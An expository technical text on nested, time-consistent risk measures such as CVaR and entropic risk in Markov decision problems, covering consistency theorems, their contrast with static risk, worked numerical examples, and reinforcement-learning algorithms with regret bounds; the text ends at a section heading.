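Time consistency rules out only a reversal in risk ranking that would happen whatever the news turned out to be, and that the planner could therefore predict. Rojas and Lee suggest a quick test under which consistency is lacking if new information can change the agent's mind about which of two things is riskier. Taken literally, this test is too strict. Suppose X costs 30 after a fault and nothing otherwise, while Y costs nothing after a fault and 20 otherwise. At the start, nested CVaR gives X a value of 30 and Y a value of 20, so Y looks less risky. If no fault develops, X costs 0 and Y costs 20, and the ranking flips. The ranking by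 expected cost also flips, from 15 against 10 to 0 against 20.

### Why a consistent measure has to be nested

Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that, under a few conditions, nesting is the only way to get time consistency. Coache and Jaimungal (2022) restate the theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*. Any monotone, time-consistent measure is a nest of one-step measures if a known present cost adds exactly its own amount and a stream of zero costs has a value of zero.

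The proof replaces all future costs with a single cost. Take any stream of costs from time t+1 onward, and let v be its risk value at t+1, which may differ between situations. A simpler stream that charges v at t+1 and nothing afterwards also has the value v at t+1, because a known cost adds exactly its own amount and the later zeros add nothing. The two streams therefore have equal values in every situation at t+1, so by time consistency they have equal values at t. At t, the simpler stream has only one uncertain cost, which arrives one step ahead, so a one-step measure is enough to value it. Repeating the replacement at every time gives the nested formula.

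From time consistency alone, Gérard and colleagues derive a function of earlier costs and later values, but this function need not add the two. For example, a planner could score prospects by the average of exp(μX), where X is the total cost. These scores rank prospects exactly as the entropic measure does, so they are time-consistent. But to get the present score, the planner multiplies the later score by exp(μC), where C is the present cost, and takes the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by μ at every step turns the product into a sum and gives the nested entropic measure. The additive form therefore comes from the condition on known costs.

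Normalisation matters less. It excludes measures that add a amount merely because time passes, such as expected cost plus 1 for each remaining step. The proof does not use convexity. Gérard and colleagues compared the assumptions in several well-known papers and found that most of the papers required convexity, but Ruszczyński's did not. Convexity is still useful because the dual form depends on it.

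By the theorem, anyone who accepts the case for consistency and measures risk in units of cost only has to choose the one-step measure at each step. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński note that most static measures of a final cost have no nested form, so no choice of one-step measures reproduces them.

### The risk-averse Bellman equation

A one-step measure may depend on the whole history. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, argue that this freedom has little practical value and makes the optimisation intractable. The usual remedy is a Markov risk measure, whose one-step value depends only on the current state, the distribution of the next state and the value attached to each next state. *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2012) states that, given the current state, neither the form of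 the one-step measure nor its parameters may depend on the earlier history.

The parameters may still vary from state to state. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, allow CVaR with a different tail share in each state, so a planner could be stricter near a cliff than on open ground. *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) lets μ in the entropic measure depend on the whole history, which keeps the measure time-consistent but no longer Markov. According to *An Integrated Transportation Distance Between Kernels and Approximate Dynamic Risk Evaluation* (2023), any family of one-step mappings that is monotone, normalised and translation invariant defines a time-consistent Markov risk measure.

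Plain time consistency would also let a one-step measure treat a cost of 30 on heads differently from a cost of 30 on tails. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński rule this out with a stricter condition, which compares the probability distributions of the later values instead of comparing the values situation by situation. If, for every threshold, X is no more likely than Y to have a later value above it, then X must be no riskier now. Each one-step measure then depends only on the distribution of later values.

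For a Markov risk measure, the lowest achievable value from state x satisfies

V_t(x) = min over a of ρ[ c(x, a, X′) + V_{t+1}(X′) ]

Here, a is the action, X′ is the random next state and c is the cost of the step. If ρ is an expectation, this is the ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming.

A policy that depends only on the current state and time can achieve this minimum. Suppose V_{t+1}(x′) is the lowest value that any policy can achieve from x′, even one that remembers the whole history. Any policy's value in each next state is then at least V_{t+1}(x′), so by monotonicity its value at time t is at least ρ[c + V_{t+1}(X′)] for the action it takes. The minimising action achieves the lowest of these bounds, and finding it requires only x and t. By translation invariance, money already spent adds the same amount to the value of every action and does not change their ranking, so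 the planner needs no running total, unlike with static CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner extend the result to unbounded costs and very general state spaces, under continuity and compactness conditions that ensure a best action exists.

The result requires the nested measure to be the objective. Chow and Pavone instead minimise expected cost subject to a limit on nested risk. Their recursion has to track the current risk limit as well as the state, because the planner can accept more risk in one possible next state in exchange for less in another.

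### Infinite horizons and discounting

If the problem never ends, the recursion has no last step to start from. A discount factor β below 1 solves this by shrinking the weight of later values:

V(x) = min over a of ρ[ c(x, a, X′) + βV(X′) ]

Suppose two guesses at V differ by at most d in every state. After one pass through the equation, they differ by at most βd, because ρ is monotone and translation invariant and so cannot magnify a uniform gap. Repeated passes therefore converge to a single solution from any bounded starting guess, and the best action in each state does not change over time. For example, consider a planner who chooses between plan A and plan B in every period, with β = 0.9 and CVaR at level 0.9. Starting from a guess of 0, the first three passes give 10, 19 and 27.1, and later passes approach 100, the value of choosing plan A forever.

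The equation discounts the later risk value, but one can also discount each cost back to the starting date before measuring any risk. The two methods agree if ρ is positively homogeneous, as CVaR is, but can differ otherwise. Bäuerle and Glauner discount the costs, and they assume a coherent measure for their result that using one fixed rule forever is optimal.

Without that assumption, discounting can change the planner's risk aversion, as it does with the entropic measure. Multiplying a cost by β has the same effect as multiplying μ by β and then scaling the result, so risk aversion fades with distance from the starting date. With μ = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the planner chooses plan A in the first 13 periods and plan B in every period after that. The planner never reverses this plan, but the choice depends on the period. If the planner discounts the later risk value instead, plan A is best in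 every period. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) also departs from conventional discounting in its general theory of risk-sensitive control.

Without discounting, the nested risk of the total cost can be infinite even when the expected total is small. Suppose a process costs 1 per step and continues after each step with probability 0.5. The expected total is 2. Under nested CVaR at level 0.9, the process continues in all of the worst tenth of next-step outcomes, so the value would have to satisfy V = 1 + V, which no finite number does. A discount factor of 0.9 would bring the value down to 10. If the process instead continues with probability 0.05, without discounting, the equation becomes V = 1 + 0.5V and the value is 2, against an expected total of about 1.05. Çavuş and Ruszczyński call a system "risk-transient" if its risk stays finite over an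 infinite horizon, and they derive conditions for this. Risk-transience is a stronger requirement than eventual stopping with probability 1.

### Whether the measure covers the choice of action

So far the policy has picked one action in each state, so all the uncertainty has come from what happens after the action. Bäuerle and Glauner apply the one-step measure to the random disturbance that moves the system after the action. Çavuş and Ruszczyński apply it to the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. There are two natural ways to extend the recursion to a policy that chooses actions at random.

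The transition-only convention measures the risk of each action separately and then averages over the policy's choice:

V(x) = Σ π(a|x) ρ[ c(x, a, X′) + V(X′) ]

The joint convention, which Coache and Jaimungal use, draws the action and the next state together and applies the measure once:

V(x) = ρ[ c(x, A, X′) + V(X′) ], with A drawn from π

The transition-only and joint values can differ greatly. Suppose a policy takes an action that costs exactly 100 with probability 0.05, and otherwise takes an action that costs nothing. Its cost has the same distribution as plan B's. At level 0.9, the joint value is 50, but the transition-only value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 because neither action has an uncertain result.

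For CVaR, the joint value is never lower than the transition-only value. In the reserve form, the joint convention uses one reserve C for all actions, while the transition-only convention uses the best reserve for each action, which can lower the average but never raise it. Randomising therefore never helps a planner who minimises nested CVaR, since under either convention some single action does at least as well.

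With other measures, Çavuş and Ruszczyński show, a random policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one. This cannot happen under the transition-only convention, because an average of the actions' values is never below the smallest of them. It can happen under the joint convention with one of their example measures, the mean plus the average overrun above the mean. Suppose one action costs 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, which gives a value of 9 + 0.9 = 9.9. Another costs 9 with probability 0.9 and 14 otherwise, which gives 9.5 + 0.45 = 9.95. A fair coin flip between the two actions has a value of 9.25 + 0.575 = 9.825, lower than either.

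The case for the joint convention is that someone who bears a cost of 100 has no reason to care whether it came from a random transition or from the policy's random choice of action. The transition-only convention suits a planner who sees random action choice as a temporary aid to learning and wants to assess only the risks that will remain once the policy stops randomizing.

In text generation, the risk measure ρ has no effect under the transition-only convention. The chosen token determines the next state, so no uncertainty remains for ρ to measure. Normalisation and translation invariance make the risk of a known cost equal to that cost. The recursion therefore only averages over tokens, which gives the expected total cost at every level α.

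Suppose a language model's own token choices generate all the randomness in the gamble. With probability 0.5 it begins a risky line of text and then, with probability 0.05, produces a continuation with a cost of 100. The transition-only value is 2.5 at every level, while the joint value at level 0.9 is 50. A nested measure must therefore cover the draw of each token to be sensitive to a language model's rare outputs, unless something outside the model, such as a user's reply, adds randomness between tokens.

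## How nested and whole-trajectory risk differ

Suppose a cost of 100 occurs with probability 0.01, and a planner uses CVaR at level 0.9. If a single draw determines whether the cost occurs, the worst tenth of outcomes contains the 1% that cost 100 and another 9% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 10. Now suppose the cost occurs only if two independent events happen in sequence, each with probability 0.1. The total cost has the same distribution, so static CVaR is still 10, but nested CVaR is 100. After the first event, the cost has a 10% chance of occurring, so it makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes and the CVaR at that point is 100. At the start, there is a 10% chance of reaching that value, so the same calculation gives 100 again.

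The nested value depends on how the two steps share the uncertainty:

| Probability of first event | Probability of second event | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |

The first and last rows show that moving the whole draw from the first step to the second does not change the risk, because both steps use the same level. The increase comes from learning the outcome gradually.

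Oddly, a planner who minimises nested CVaR would pay 99 at the start to avoid a 1% chance of paying 100. The same planner would also pay up to 90 to learn the outcome of the first event only after the second is settled, because the delay merges the two steps into one.

### Limits that multiply

The dual form of CVaR explains the gap. At level 0.9, an adversary may make an outcome up to 10 times as likely. Static CVaR applies this limit once, to the whole trajectory, while nested CVaR applies it at every step. Over two steps, a trajectory can therefore become up to 100 times as likely under nested CVaR, and over T steps at level α, up to (1/(1−α))^T times as likely. In the example, the adversary raises the probability of each event from 0.1 to 1, which makes the cost of 100 certain.

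So nested CVaR over T steps never exceeds static CVaR with a tail share of (1−α)^T. At level 0.9, two steps can be as strict as static CVaR at level 0.99, and ten steps can be as strict as static CVaR with a tail share of one in ten billion. To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten steps, the planner would have to limit each step to a factor of about 1.26, which is CVaR at level 0.21.

Over long horizons, nested CVaR can therefore come close to the worst case. The adversary can make a path certain if every step on it has a probability of at least 1−α. At level 0.9, a cost of 100 that requires ten successive events, each with probability 0.1, has a nested value of 100. If each event has probability 0.05, the adversary can raise each probability only to 0.5, so the nested value is about 0.1.

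Gagne and Dayan show how such a path can determine a decision. In their example, translated into costs, one option costs 4 for certain. The other usually brings a gain, but leads to a cost of 5 if four successive events occur, each with probability 0.1. Nested CVaR at level 0.9 still assigns the second option a cost of 5 at the start, so the planner accepts the certain cost of 4 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of a cost of 5.

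Minimising a nested coherent measure can also be read as solving a robust decision problem, in which the planner does not know the exact transition probabilities and minimises the expected cost under the worst ones in some range. Takayuki Osogami proved in 2012 that the two problems are equivalent for nested measures built from certain coherent measures.

Renewing the adversary's limit at every step makes more sense than the single budget Chow and colleagues described if the errors at different steps are unrelated. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) gives an example in which the errors share a cause. It amounts to flipping a coin twice and paying 100 if the results differ. The coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the planner does not know which. Either way, the results differ with probability 0.48, so the worst expected cost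 is 48. After the first flip, however, the worst expected cost is 60, whichever side came up. A nested evaluation also gives 60 at the start, because it allows the probability of heads to change between flips.

### When nested CVaR is the lower figure

Iancu and colleagues report that managers they spoke to suspected nested measures of being "overly conservative" because the risks compound. But the paper shows that applying CVaR repeatedly does not always give a higher value than applying it once.

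For example, when fault-free runs cost 50, the gamble in the earlier fault problem has a static CVaR of 62.5 at level 0.9 but a nested CVaR of only 50. To reach 62.5, the static adversary halves the probability of a fault, then multiplies the probability of the gamble's bad result by 20, from 0.05 to 1. The factor for the whole trajectory is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which is within the static limit, but the nested adversary can't use a factor of 20 in a single step. Neither adversary's set of options contains the other's.

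Nested CVaR can also be lower than static CVaR when a harm can occur at any of several steps. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* examines a process that ends with probability 0.05 at each step. Suppose that ending before three steps are complete costs 1. The chance of this is about 0.14, so the worst tenth of runs all end early and static CVaR at level 0.9 is 1. Nested CVaR works backward through the steps, raising the chance of ending from 0.05 to 0.5 at each one, and gives 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

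Nested CVaR therefore exaggerates harms that require a series of unlikely events, and can slightly understate harms that one unlikely event at any step is enough to cause.

### Bounds between the two values

A planner may want a time-consistent measure that never understates static CVaR, or one that never overstates it. Iancu and colleagues derive both from the fact that one coherent measure never exceeds another if and only if its adversary's options are a subset of the other's.

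To get a lower bound over two steps, the planner can replace CVaR with the expectation at either step. The adversary can then change probabilities only at the other step, where it can multiply them by at most 10, so the probability of a whole trajectory is also multiplied by at most 10.

An upper bound requires the worst case at the last step. The static adversary's factor for a first-step outcome is an average of its factors for the trajectories that follow, so it cannot exceed 10. At the last step there is no such limit, as the factor of 20 showed. Using the worst case at the first step and CVaR at the last therefore does not guarantee an upper bound. The fault variant, with a static value of 62.5, shows the difference:

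| First step | Second step | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Expected cost | 50 |
| Expected cost | CVaR | 50 |
| CVaR | CVaR | 50 |
| Worst case | CVaR | 50 |
| CVaR | Worst case | 100 |

Iancu and colleagues also identify the tightest upper bound that is both coherent and time-consistent. They collect every set of next-step probabilities that the static adversary could produce at each decision point, then let a new adversary combine these sets freely. In the coin example, this bound is 60.

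For CVaR, the static adversary can make a first-step outcome extremely unlikely and put all of that outcome's remaining probability on its worst continuation, provided the other first-step outcomes can absorb the probability removed. At level 0.9, they can do so if no first-step outcome has a probability above 0.9. The tightest coherent, time-consistent measure that never understates static CVaR then uses CVaR at the first step and the worst case at every later step, so it ignores probabilities after the first step.

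If costs are never negative, nested CVaR at level 0.9 over two steps is at most 10 times static CVaR, and the opening example reaches that limit. Iancu and colleagues show that calculating the smallest such factor is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. CVaR is easier than most measures and has explicit formulas for two periods.

### Precommitted, fixed and nested planners

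Gagne and Dayan compare three planners that use CVaR at the same nominal level. The precommitted planner minimises static CVaR from the start and keeps to its plan. The fixed planner recalculates CVaR at each decision from the full distribution of remaining costs, so it may reverse its earlier plan. The nested planner uses the backward recursion. All three minimise expected cost at level 0 and approach minimising the worst-case cost as the level approaches 1.

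At intermediate levels their behaviour can differ sharply. In one simulation, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid. Leaving on the right brings a gain of 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Each move may push the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At level 0.82:

- The precommitted planner always heads right, even in the bottom row. If it had started there, it would have headed left. But the bottom row already belongs to the bad tail as seen from the start, so taking more risk there improves the original CVaR.
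- The fixed planner sets out to the right and turns back if it slips to a lower row.
- The nested planner heads left from the start.

The nested planner's caution can grow with the number of favourable opportunities. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* gives an example in which each independent stage loses 1 with probability 0.1 and gains 1 otherwise. At level 0.9, the CVaR of one stage's loss is 1. Nested CVaR adds 1 for every stage, so it is 4 after four stages and 100 after a hundred. Static CVaR is about −0.9 after four stages and −69 after a hundred, because a long run of losses becomes very unlikely. The nested planner would therefore refuse a hundred stages with an expected gain of 80. Below level 0.8, however, each stage has a negative CVaR, so the nested planner also prefers more stages.

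A precommitted planner becomes more cautious after good luck. Suppose the planner receives a prize only if it survives the process that ends with probability 0.05 at each step. If a precommitted planner starts with a tail share of 0.30, its share falls to about 0.26 after it survives one step and 0.22 after two. A nested planner keeps its share at 0.30 and behaves as if the probability of ending at each step were 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The paper calls the precommitted pattern an inverted "house money" effect, after the tendency of some gamblers to take more risk once they are ahead.

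### Why no version of CVaR has both properties

Static CVaR is law invariant, meaning that its value depends only on the distribution of total cost. Nested CVaR is time-consistent. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that very few measures are both. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, restate the theorem for bounded costs with these conditions:

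- The measure is monotone and normalised, and a known cost adds exactly its own amount.
- It is relevant, which means that a positive cost on any event with positive probability, and zero elsewhere, has a positive risk value.
- It is time-consistent.
- Its value at the start is law invariant.
- Every step brings a fresh draw from a continuous distribution, so the problem is rich enough to produce any bounded distribution of costs.

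Any measure that meets these conditions is the entropic measure for some μ, or one of its limits, the mean or the worst case. Also requiring convexity rules out negative values of μ, which describe a taste for risk. The original proof used an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough.

Expected-utility theory suggests why. If only the distribution matters, and the planner can replace any later gamble with its risk value without changing the value at the start, then mixing the same extra gamble into two options cannot change which is better. This is the independence condition, and CVaR violates it. Independence and a continuity condition together imply that the planner ranks options by the average of some function of the cost. If adding a known cost must also raise the risk value by exactly that amount, the function can only be linear or exponential.

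The theorem depends on its technical conditions. The best-case measure, which is the lowest possible cost, is law invariant and time-consistent, and only the relevance condition excludes it. The theorem also depends on the continuous draws. Suppose a problem consists of two independent events with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The four possible trajectories have probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.72, and no two different groups of them have the same total probability. Two different assignments of costs to trajectories therefore never have the same distribution, so every measure on this problem is law invariant, including nested CVaR. The theorem thus restricts rules meant to work across all distributions but places little restriction on a rule for one small decision tree.

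Among coherent measures, only the mean and the worst case are both law invariant and time-consistent. Alexander Shapiro proved this in 2012. As Uğurlu states the result, it requires an atomless probability space. Relevance does not have to be assumed separately, because a law-invariant coherent measure on such a space is never below the mean. The result fits with the Kupper–Schachermayer theorem, since the entropic measure is positively homogeneous only at its two limits, the mean and the worst case.

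### The entropic exception and discounting

With μ = 0.05, the entropic value of a 1% chance of paying 100 is about 18.1. In the two-event version, the value after the first event is about 55.1, and applying the measure again at the start also gives 18.1. The logarithm from the later step cancels the exponential from the earlier step, leaving the same average of exp(μX).

In the dual form of entropic risk, the adversary incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The KL divergence of a whole trajectory is the first step's divergence plus the expected divergence of later steps, so the total penalty is the same whether it is applied to the whole trajectory or step by step. CVaR instead limits the factor by which the adversary can increase any probability. Applying that limit separately at each step gives the adversary more freedom than applying it once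 to the whole trajectory.

Discounting can make nested and whole-trajectory risk differ again. Suppose the cost of 100 is due one step after the start and the discount factor is 0.9. If the planner discounts the cost and then measures its risk, the value is about 12.7 regardless of when the uncertainty is resolved. If the planner instead discounts the later risk value at each step, the value depends on the timing: 12.7 if the first step determines the outcome, 14.8 if the two events share the uncertainty equally, and 16.3 if the second step determines it. Multiplying a later risk value by 0.9 is equivalent to measuring the discounted cost with μ/0.9, so a higher risk aversion applies to uncertainty that lasts longer. The recursion is still time-consistent but no longer law invariant.

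Beiglböck and colleagues argue that ordinary law invariance is too strong a requirement because it ignores when information arrives. They propose "adapted" law invariance, which requires two prospects to have the same value only when they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way. For relevant, time-consistent measures with a mild continuity property, adapted law invariance holds exactly when every one-step measure depends only on the distribution of next-step values given present information. Nested CVaR satisfies this condition. The two versions in the opening example can therefore have different values without contradiction, because they are different prospects. A planner still has to decide whether the difference justifies a value of 100 instead of 10.

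### Fitting the measure to the policy

Another way around the theorems is to choose a policy first and then build later risk measures under which it stays optimal, as Shapiro and Li (2026) do in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. They want a construction that also works for non-convex measures such as VaR, because they prove that every law-invariant coherent measure on an atomless probability space is highly sensitive to small chances of very large costs. For example, adding a 0.1% chance of a cost of one million to a cost of zero raises CVaR at level 0.9 from 0 to 10,000, and larger costs would raise it without limit. VaR at the same level stays at 0. Some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage of CVaR, because it registers very large losses. Nesting can amplify the sensitivity. If the same 0.1% chance exists only in a state that the planner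 reaches with probability 0.1, static CVaR rises by 1,000 but nested CVaR rises by 10,000.

The construction starts with a chosen policy and compares it with each alternative, one step at a time. For each alternative, the chosen policy's current cost must be no higher than the alternative's on some event with positive probability. The new one-step measure subtracts the chosen policy's cost from the cost under evaluation, applies the original measure conditional on that event, and takes the highest result over all alternatives. The chosen policy then scores 0 in every state and every alternative scores at least 0, so switching never lowers the score.

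The proof is sound, but the result is little help in choosing a policy. In the original fault problem, the planner can repair safely for 30 or gamble on a 5% chance of paying 100. If the gamble is the chosen policy, it scores 0 and the repair scores 30. If the repair is the chosen policy, it scores 0 and the gamble scores 70. Even a repair costing 99 would score lower than the gamble if it were the chosen policy, because it is cheaper in the 5% of cases where the gamble goes wrong. The score of 0 also doesn't measure the chosen policy's actual cost.

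The condition on current costs also excludes some sensible policies. Suppose maintenance costs 10 today and prevents a cost of 100 tomorrow, while doing nothing costs 0 today. The construction does not cover maintenance, because it is never cheaper at the current step. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the policy and are not law invariant. The construction shows that time consistency is a weak requirement if one may choose the later measures to fit the desired answer.

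### Excessive caution or protection at every stage

Critics object to the size of nested risk values, and Haskell and colleagues report a further argument that nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify. Static CVaR is a single tail average, whereas nested CVaR is a tail average of later tail averages. A planner using a nested measure must also, in principle, specify a one-step measure for every period and state. Rojas and Lee likewise say the main attraction of static measures is their interpretability.

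Nested CVaR has a clear meaning, however, if someone must meet a risk requirement at every stage. Suppose a regulator makes a firm hold a reserve equal to its CVaR at each date. In the two-event example, a firm that uses static CVaR holds 10 at the start but has a 10% chance of suddenly needing 100. A firm that holds the nested value of 100 can already meet that demand, which helps if raising money in a crisis is expensive or impossible. If nobody checks the reserve between the start and the end, the second firm ties up an extra 90 without reducing its costs.

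A nested objective also doesn't guarantee a better tail in practice. *Depth or Description?* (2026) compares a nested measure with ordinary averaging in planners that can gather information before acting. At level 0.95, the nested measure improved the average result in the worst outcomes by 0.024 with one step of lookahead and by 0.040 with two, but worsened the overall mean by 0.027 and 0.037. The interval for the one-step improvement extends down to zero. With a small weight on risk, the nested planner could do worse in the tail than ordinary averaging. Useful information spreads out the later values, and the nested measure penalises that spread, so the planner gathered less information and took the bold action without its protection. The planner in the opening example who would pay not to hear the news has the same weakness.

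## Computing and learning policies under nested risk

A planner who knows the costs and transition probabilities can minimise nested CVaR by value iteration, which applies the risk-averse Bellman equation from the last step back to the first. The update for one state and action, called a backup, sorts the possible next states from highest value to lowest. It takes states from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to 1−α, counting only part of the last state's probability if necessary. It then averages the values over that share and adds the cost of the step.

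Suppose an action costs 3 and leads to one of three states:

| Value of next state | Probability | Part in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

At level 0.9, the tail average is (0.04 × 100 + 0.06 × 20)/0.1 = 52, so the action has a value of 55, although its expected cost is only 10.2. If the planner could instead end the problem at a cost of 40, it would do so under nested CVaR but would take the original action under expected cost. The planner repeats the backup for every action, keeps the lowest result as the value of the current state, and moves on to the next state.

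This takes little more computation than averaging. A backup over S next states takes on the order of S log S operations, mostly for sorting (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022, *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*).

### Why learning is harder

In reinforcement learning, the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them by acting. Estimating a tail takes more data than estimating a mean. Plan B costs 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, so after 20 trials there is a 36% chance that the learner has seen no bad outcome. Its estimates of the CVaR at level 0.9 and the mean are then both 0, when the true values are 50 and 5. As long as bad outcomes make up less than a tenth of the trials, the CVaR estimate is exactly ten times the estimated mean, and its error is ten times the error in the mean. Estimating the CVaR to within one unit of cost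 therefore takes about a hundred times as many trials as estimating the mean that accurately.

A nested measure adds a second difficulty because each backup relies on estimates of later values. Jiang and Powell note that each observation therefore comes from an imperfect distribution of future costs, so observations are biased and errors compound over time. Estimating a static quantile or CVaR from direct samples of the total cost avoids this problem.

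Errors in rarely visited states can also have a large effect. In the three-state example, the worst state has a probability of 0.04 but a weight of 0.4 in the tail average. If the learner's estimate of that state's value is wrong by 10, the backup is wrong by 4, compared with 0.4 under expected cost. These weights multiply over several steps. In the earlier example of two successive events, each with probability 0.1, the state after the first event determines the whole nested value, but the learner visits it in only 10% of runs and sees the cost in 1%.

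A learner with a simulator can generate rare events more often and correct for the changed probabilities, which is called importance sampling. At first it doesn't know which events matter, because that depends on the values it is trying to learn. Jiang and Powell's algorithm shifts its sampling toward the risky region as its value estimates develop. They tested it on bidding for energy storage. The method handles only a finite number of states and actions, and it needs a simulator because the learner can't otherwise choose which random events to see.

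### Regret bounds and the cost of rare states

Du and colleagues measured the difficulty of learning nested CVaR, which they call iterated CVaR, by its regret. This is the total, over K runs, of the gap between the nested CVaR of the policy used and the lowest achievable value. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past runs and performs value iteration on the estimates, with an adjustment that encourages exploration. In terms of costs, it lowers the estimated value of each action by an amount proportional to

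H / ((1−α)√n)

where H is the number of steps and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. Rarely tried actions therefore look cheap, and the learner keeps trying them until it has enough data to know better. The 1−α in the denominator makes the adjustment larger when the measure depends on a smaller tail.

For S states, A actions and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic terms, at most of order

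F × HS√(KHA) / (1−α), where F = min{ 1/√w_min, 1/√((1−α)^(H−1)) }

Here w_min is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at any step. The bound grows with √K, so the average gap per run shrinks toward zero.

The factor F captures the effect of rare states. It comes from comparing how often the learner visits a state with how much weight the nested measure gives it. Over H−1 transitions, the adversary's per-step limits multiply to 1/(1−α)^(H−1). Since no probability can exceed 1, the adversary can also multiply the probability of reaching a state by at most 1/w_min. F is the square root of the smaller limit. With five steps and α = 0.9, the first limit is 10,000. If the probability of reaching the rarest state is 0.001, the second is 1,000, so F is about 32.

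Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of factor in general. One of their examples is a chain of states in which each state leads to the next with a probability slightly or moderately above 1−α. Only the last state offers a real choice, between one good action and several slightly worse ones. This choice matters a great deal because the nested adversary can make the run certain to reach it. But if the chain has five states and each link has a probability of 0.2, the learner reaches the last state in only one run out of 625. Regret in examples of this type is at least of order H√(AK/((1−α)w_min)).

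The number of runs needed to find a policy within ε of the best has a similar bound. Up to logarithmic terms, it is at most of order

F² × H³S²A / (ε²(1−α)²)

With F² = 1,000 and a level of 0.9, the upper bound on the number of runs is 100,000 times its value for expected cost, though a particular problem may need far fewer.

Both bounds become infinite as α approaches 1, but learning to minimise the worst-case cost is easier in one respect, because the learner only needs to know which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities. Du and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret stops growing after enough runs. An undiscovered next state can only make an action look better than it is, so the learner keeps choosing that action until it finds the state. The total regret can still be large if some possible transitions are very rare. The learner also can't easily tell when to stop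 exploring, because it is hard to distinguish an impossible transition from one that hasn't happened yet.

Du and colleagues tested their nested CVaR algorithm in a small simulated problem. One action gains 0.4 with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise, while the alternatives gain 1 or 0 with equal probability. Over 10,000 runs at level 0.95, the algorithm had much lower regret than a method for expected reward and one based on exponential utility. This is weak evidence that the algorithm learns faster, because a learner that maximises expected reward should choose an even gamble. That is the wrong action under nested CVaR, so its regret keeps growing however well it learns.

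### Problems with too many states to count

Du and colleagues' bound is of little use when S is huge or infinite. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table of transition probabilities with a formula. In the simplest version, each probability is a weighted sum of d known features, so the learner only has to estimate the d weights for each step.

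CVaR complicates this because the tail average is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. The reserve form of CVaR solves the problem because, for a fixed reserve C, the expected overrun beyond C is linear in the probabilities. The learner can therefore estimate the overrun by regression for each reserve in a grid and keep the reserve with the lowest total. It also doesn't need to sort the next states.

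The resulting regret is at most of order √((d²H⁴ + dH⁶)K / (1−α)^(H+1)), again up to logarithmic terms. This bound no longer depends on the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with the number of steps, which Chen and colleagues prove is unavoidable in general. Over 500 steps, the factor 1/√((1−α)^(H+1)) is about 12 at level 0.01 and more than 10²⁵⁰ at level 0.9. For long sequences, the guarantee is therefore informative only at levels close to zero, where nested CVaR applies little risk aversion at each step.

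### Actor-critic methods

Coache and Jaimungal use neural networks to handle continuous states and actions, and their method covers convex risk measures in general, including CVaR and the entropic measure. An actor network represents the policy, and a critic network estimates the nested risk of the remaining costs from each state. Training alternates between fitting the critic to the current policy and updating the actor to reduce the estimated risk.

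To train the critic, the algorithm runs the policy and then simulates M extra transitions from each visited state. Each extra transition gives one sample of the current cost plus the critic's estimate of the later risk. The algorithm applies the one-step risk measure to these M samples and moves the critic's prediction toward the result. With M = 1,000 and a risk level of 0.9, 100 of the transitions from each state fall in the tail, and 100 runs of 20 steps require two million extra transitions. The simulator must also be able to restart from any state. Coache and Jaimungal acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of computation.

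The actor uses the weights that the dual-form adversary would choose. For CVaR, the contribution of a sampled action to the update at one step is

(weight) × (cost plus later value − VaR) × (gradient of log π)

Only outcomes above the VaR contribute to this term, so the update makes actions that led into the tail less likely and ignores differences between good outcomes. If the sampled costs are distributed like plan B's, 95% of the samples contribute nothing. Another term uses the same weights to account for how the policy change affects later values.

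Coache and Jaimungal applied the method to trading, option hedging and a robot that avoids obstacles. They also proved that a large enough neural network can approximate the value function of a fixed policy as closely as desired. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

Later work by Coache, Jaimungal and Álvaro Cartea removed the extra simulations for a class of measures that includes CVaR. The method relies on elicitability. A statistic is elicitable if it minimises the average of some scoring rule, as the mean minimises the average squared error. CVaR is elicitable only together with VaR, so the critic can predict both for each state and learn from the score of the single transition that followed. One transition per state is enough because the network combines information from similar states. The learner can therefore train on ordinary complete runs, although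 most of the data still falls outside the tail.

### When feedback compares whole trajectories

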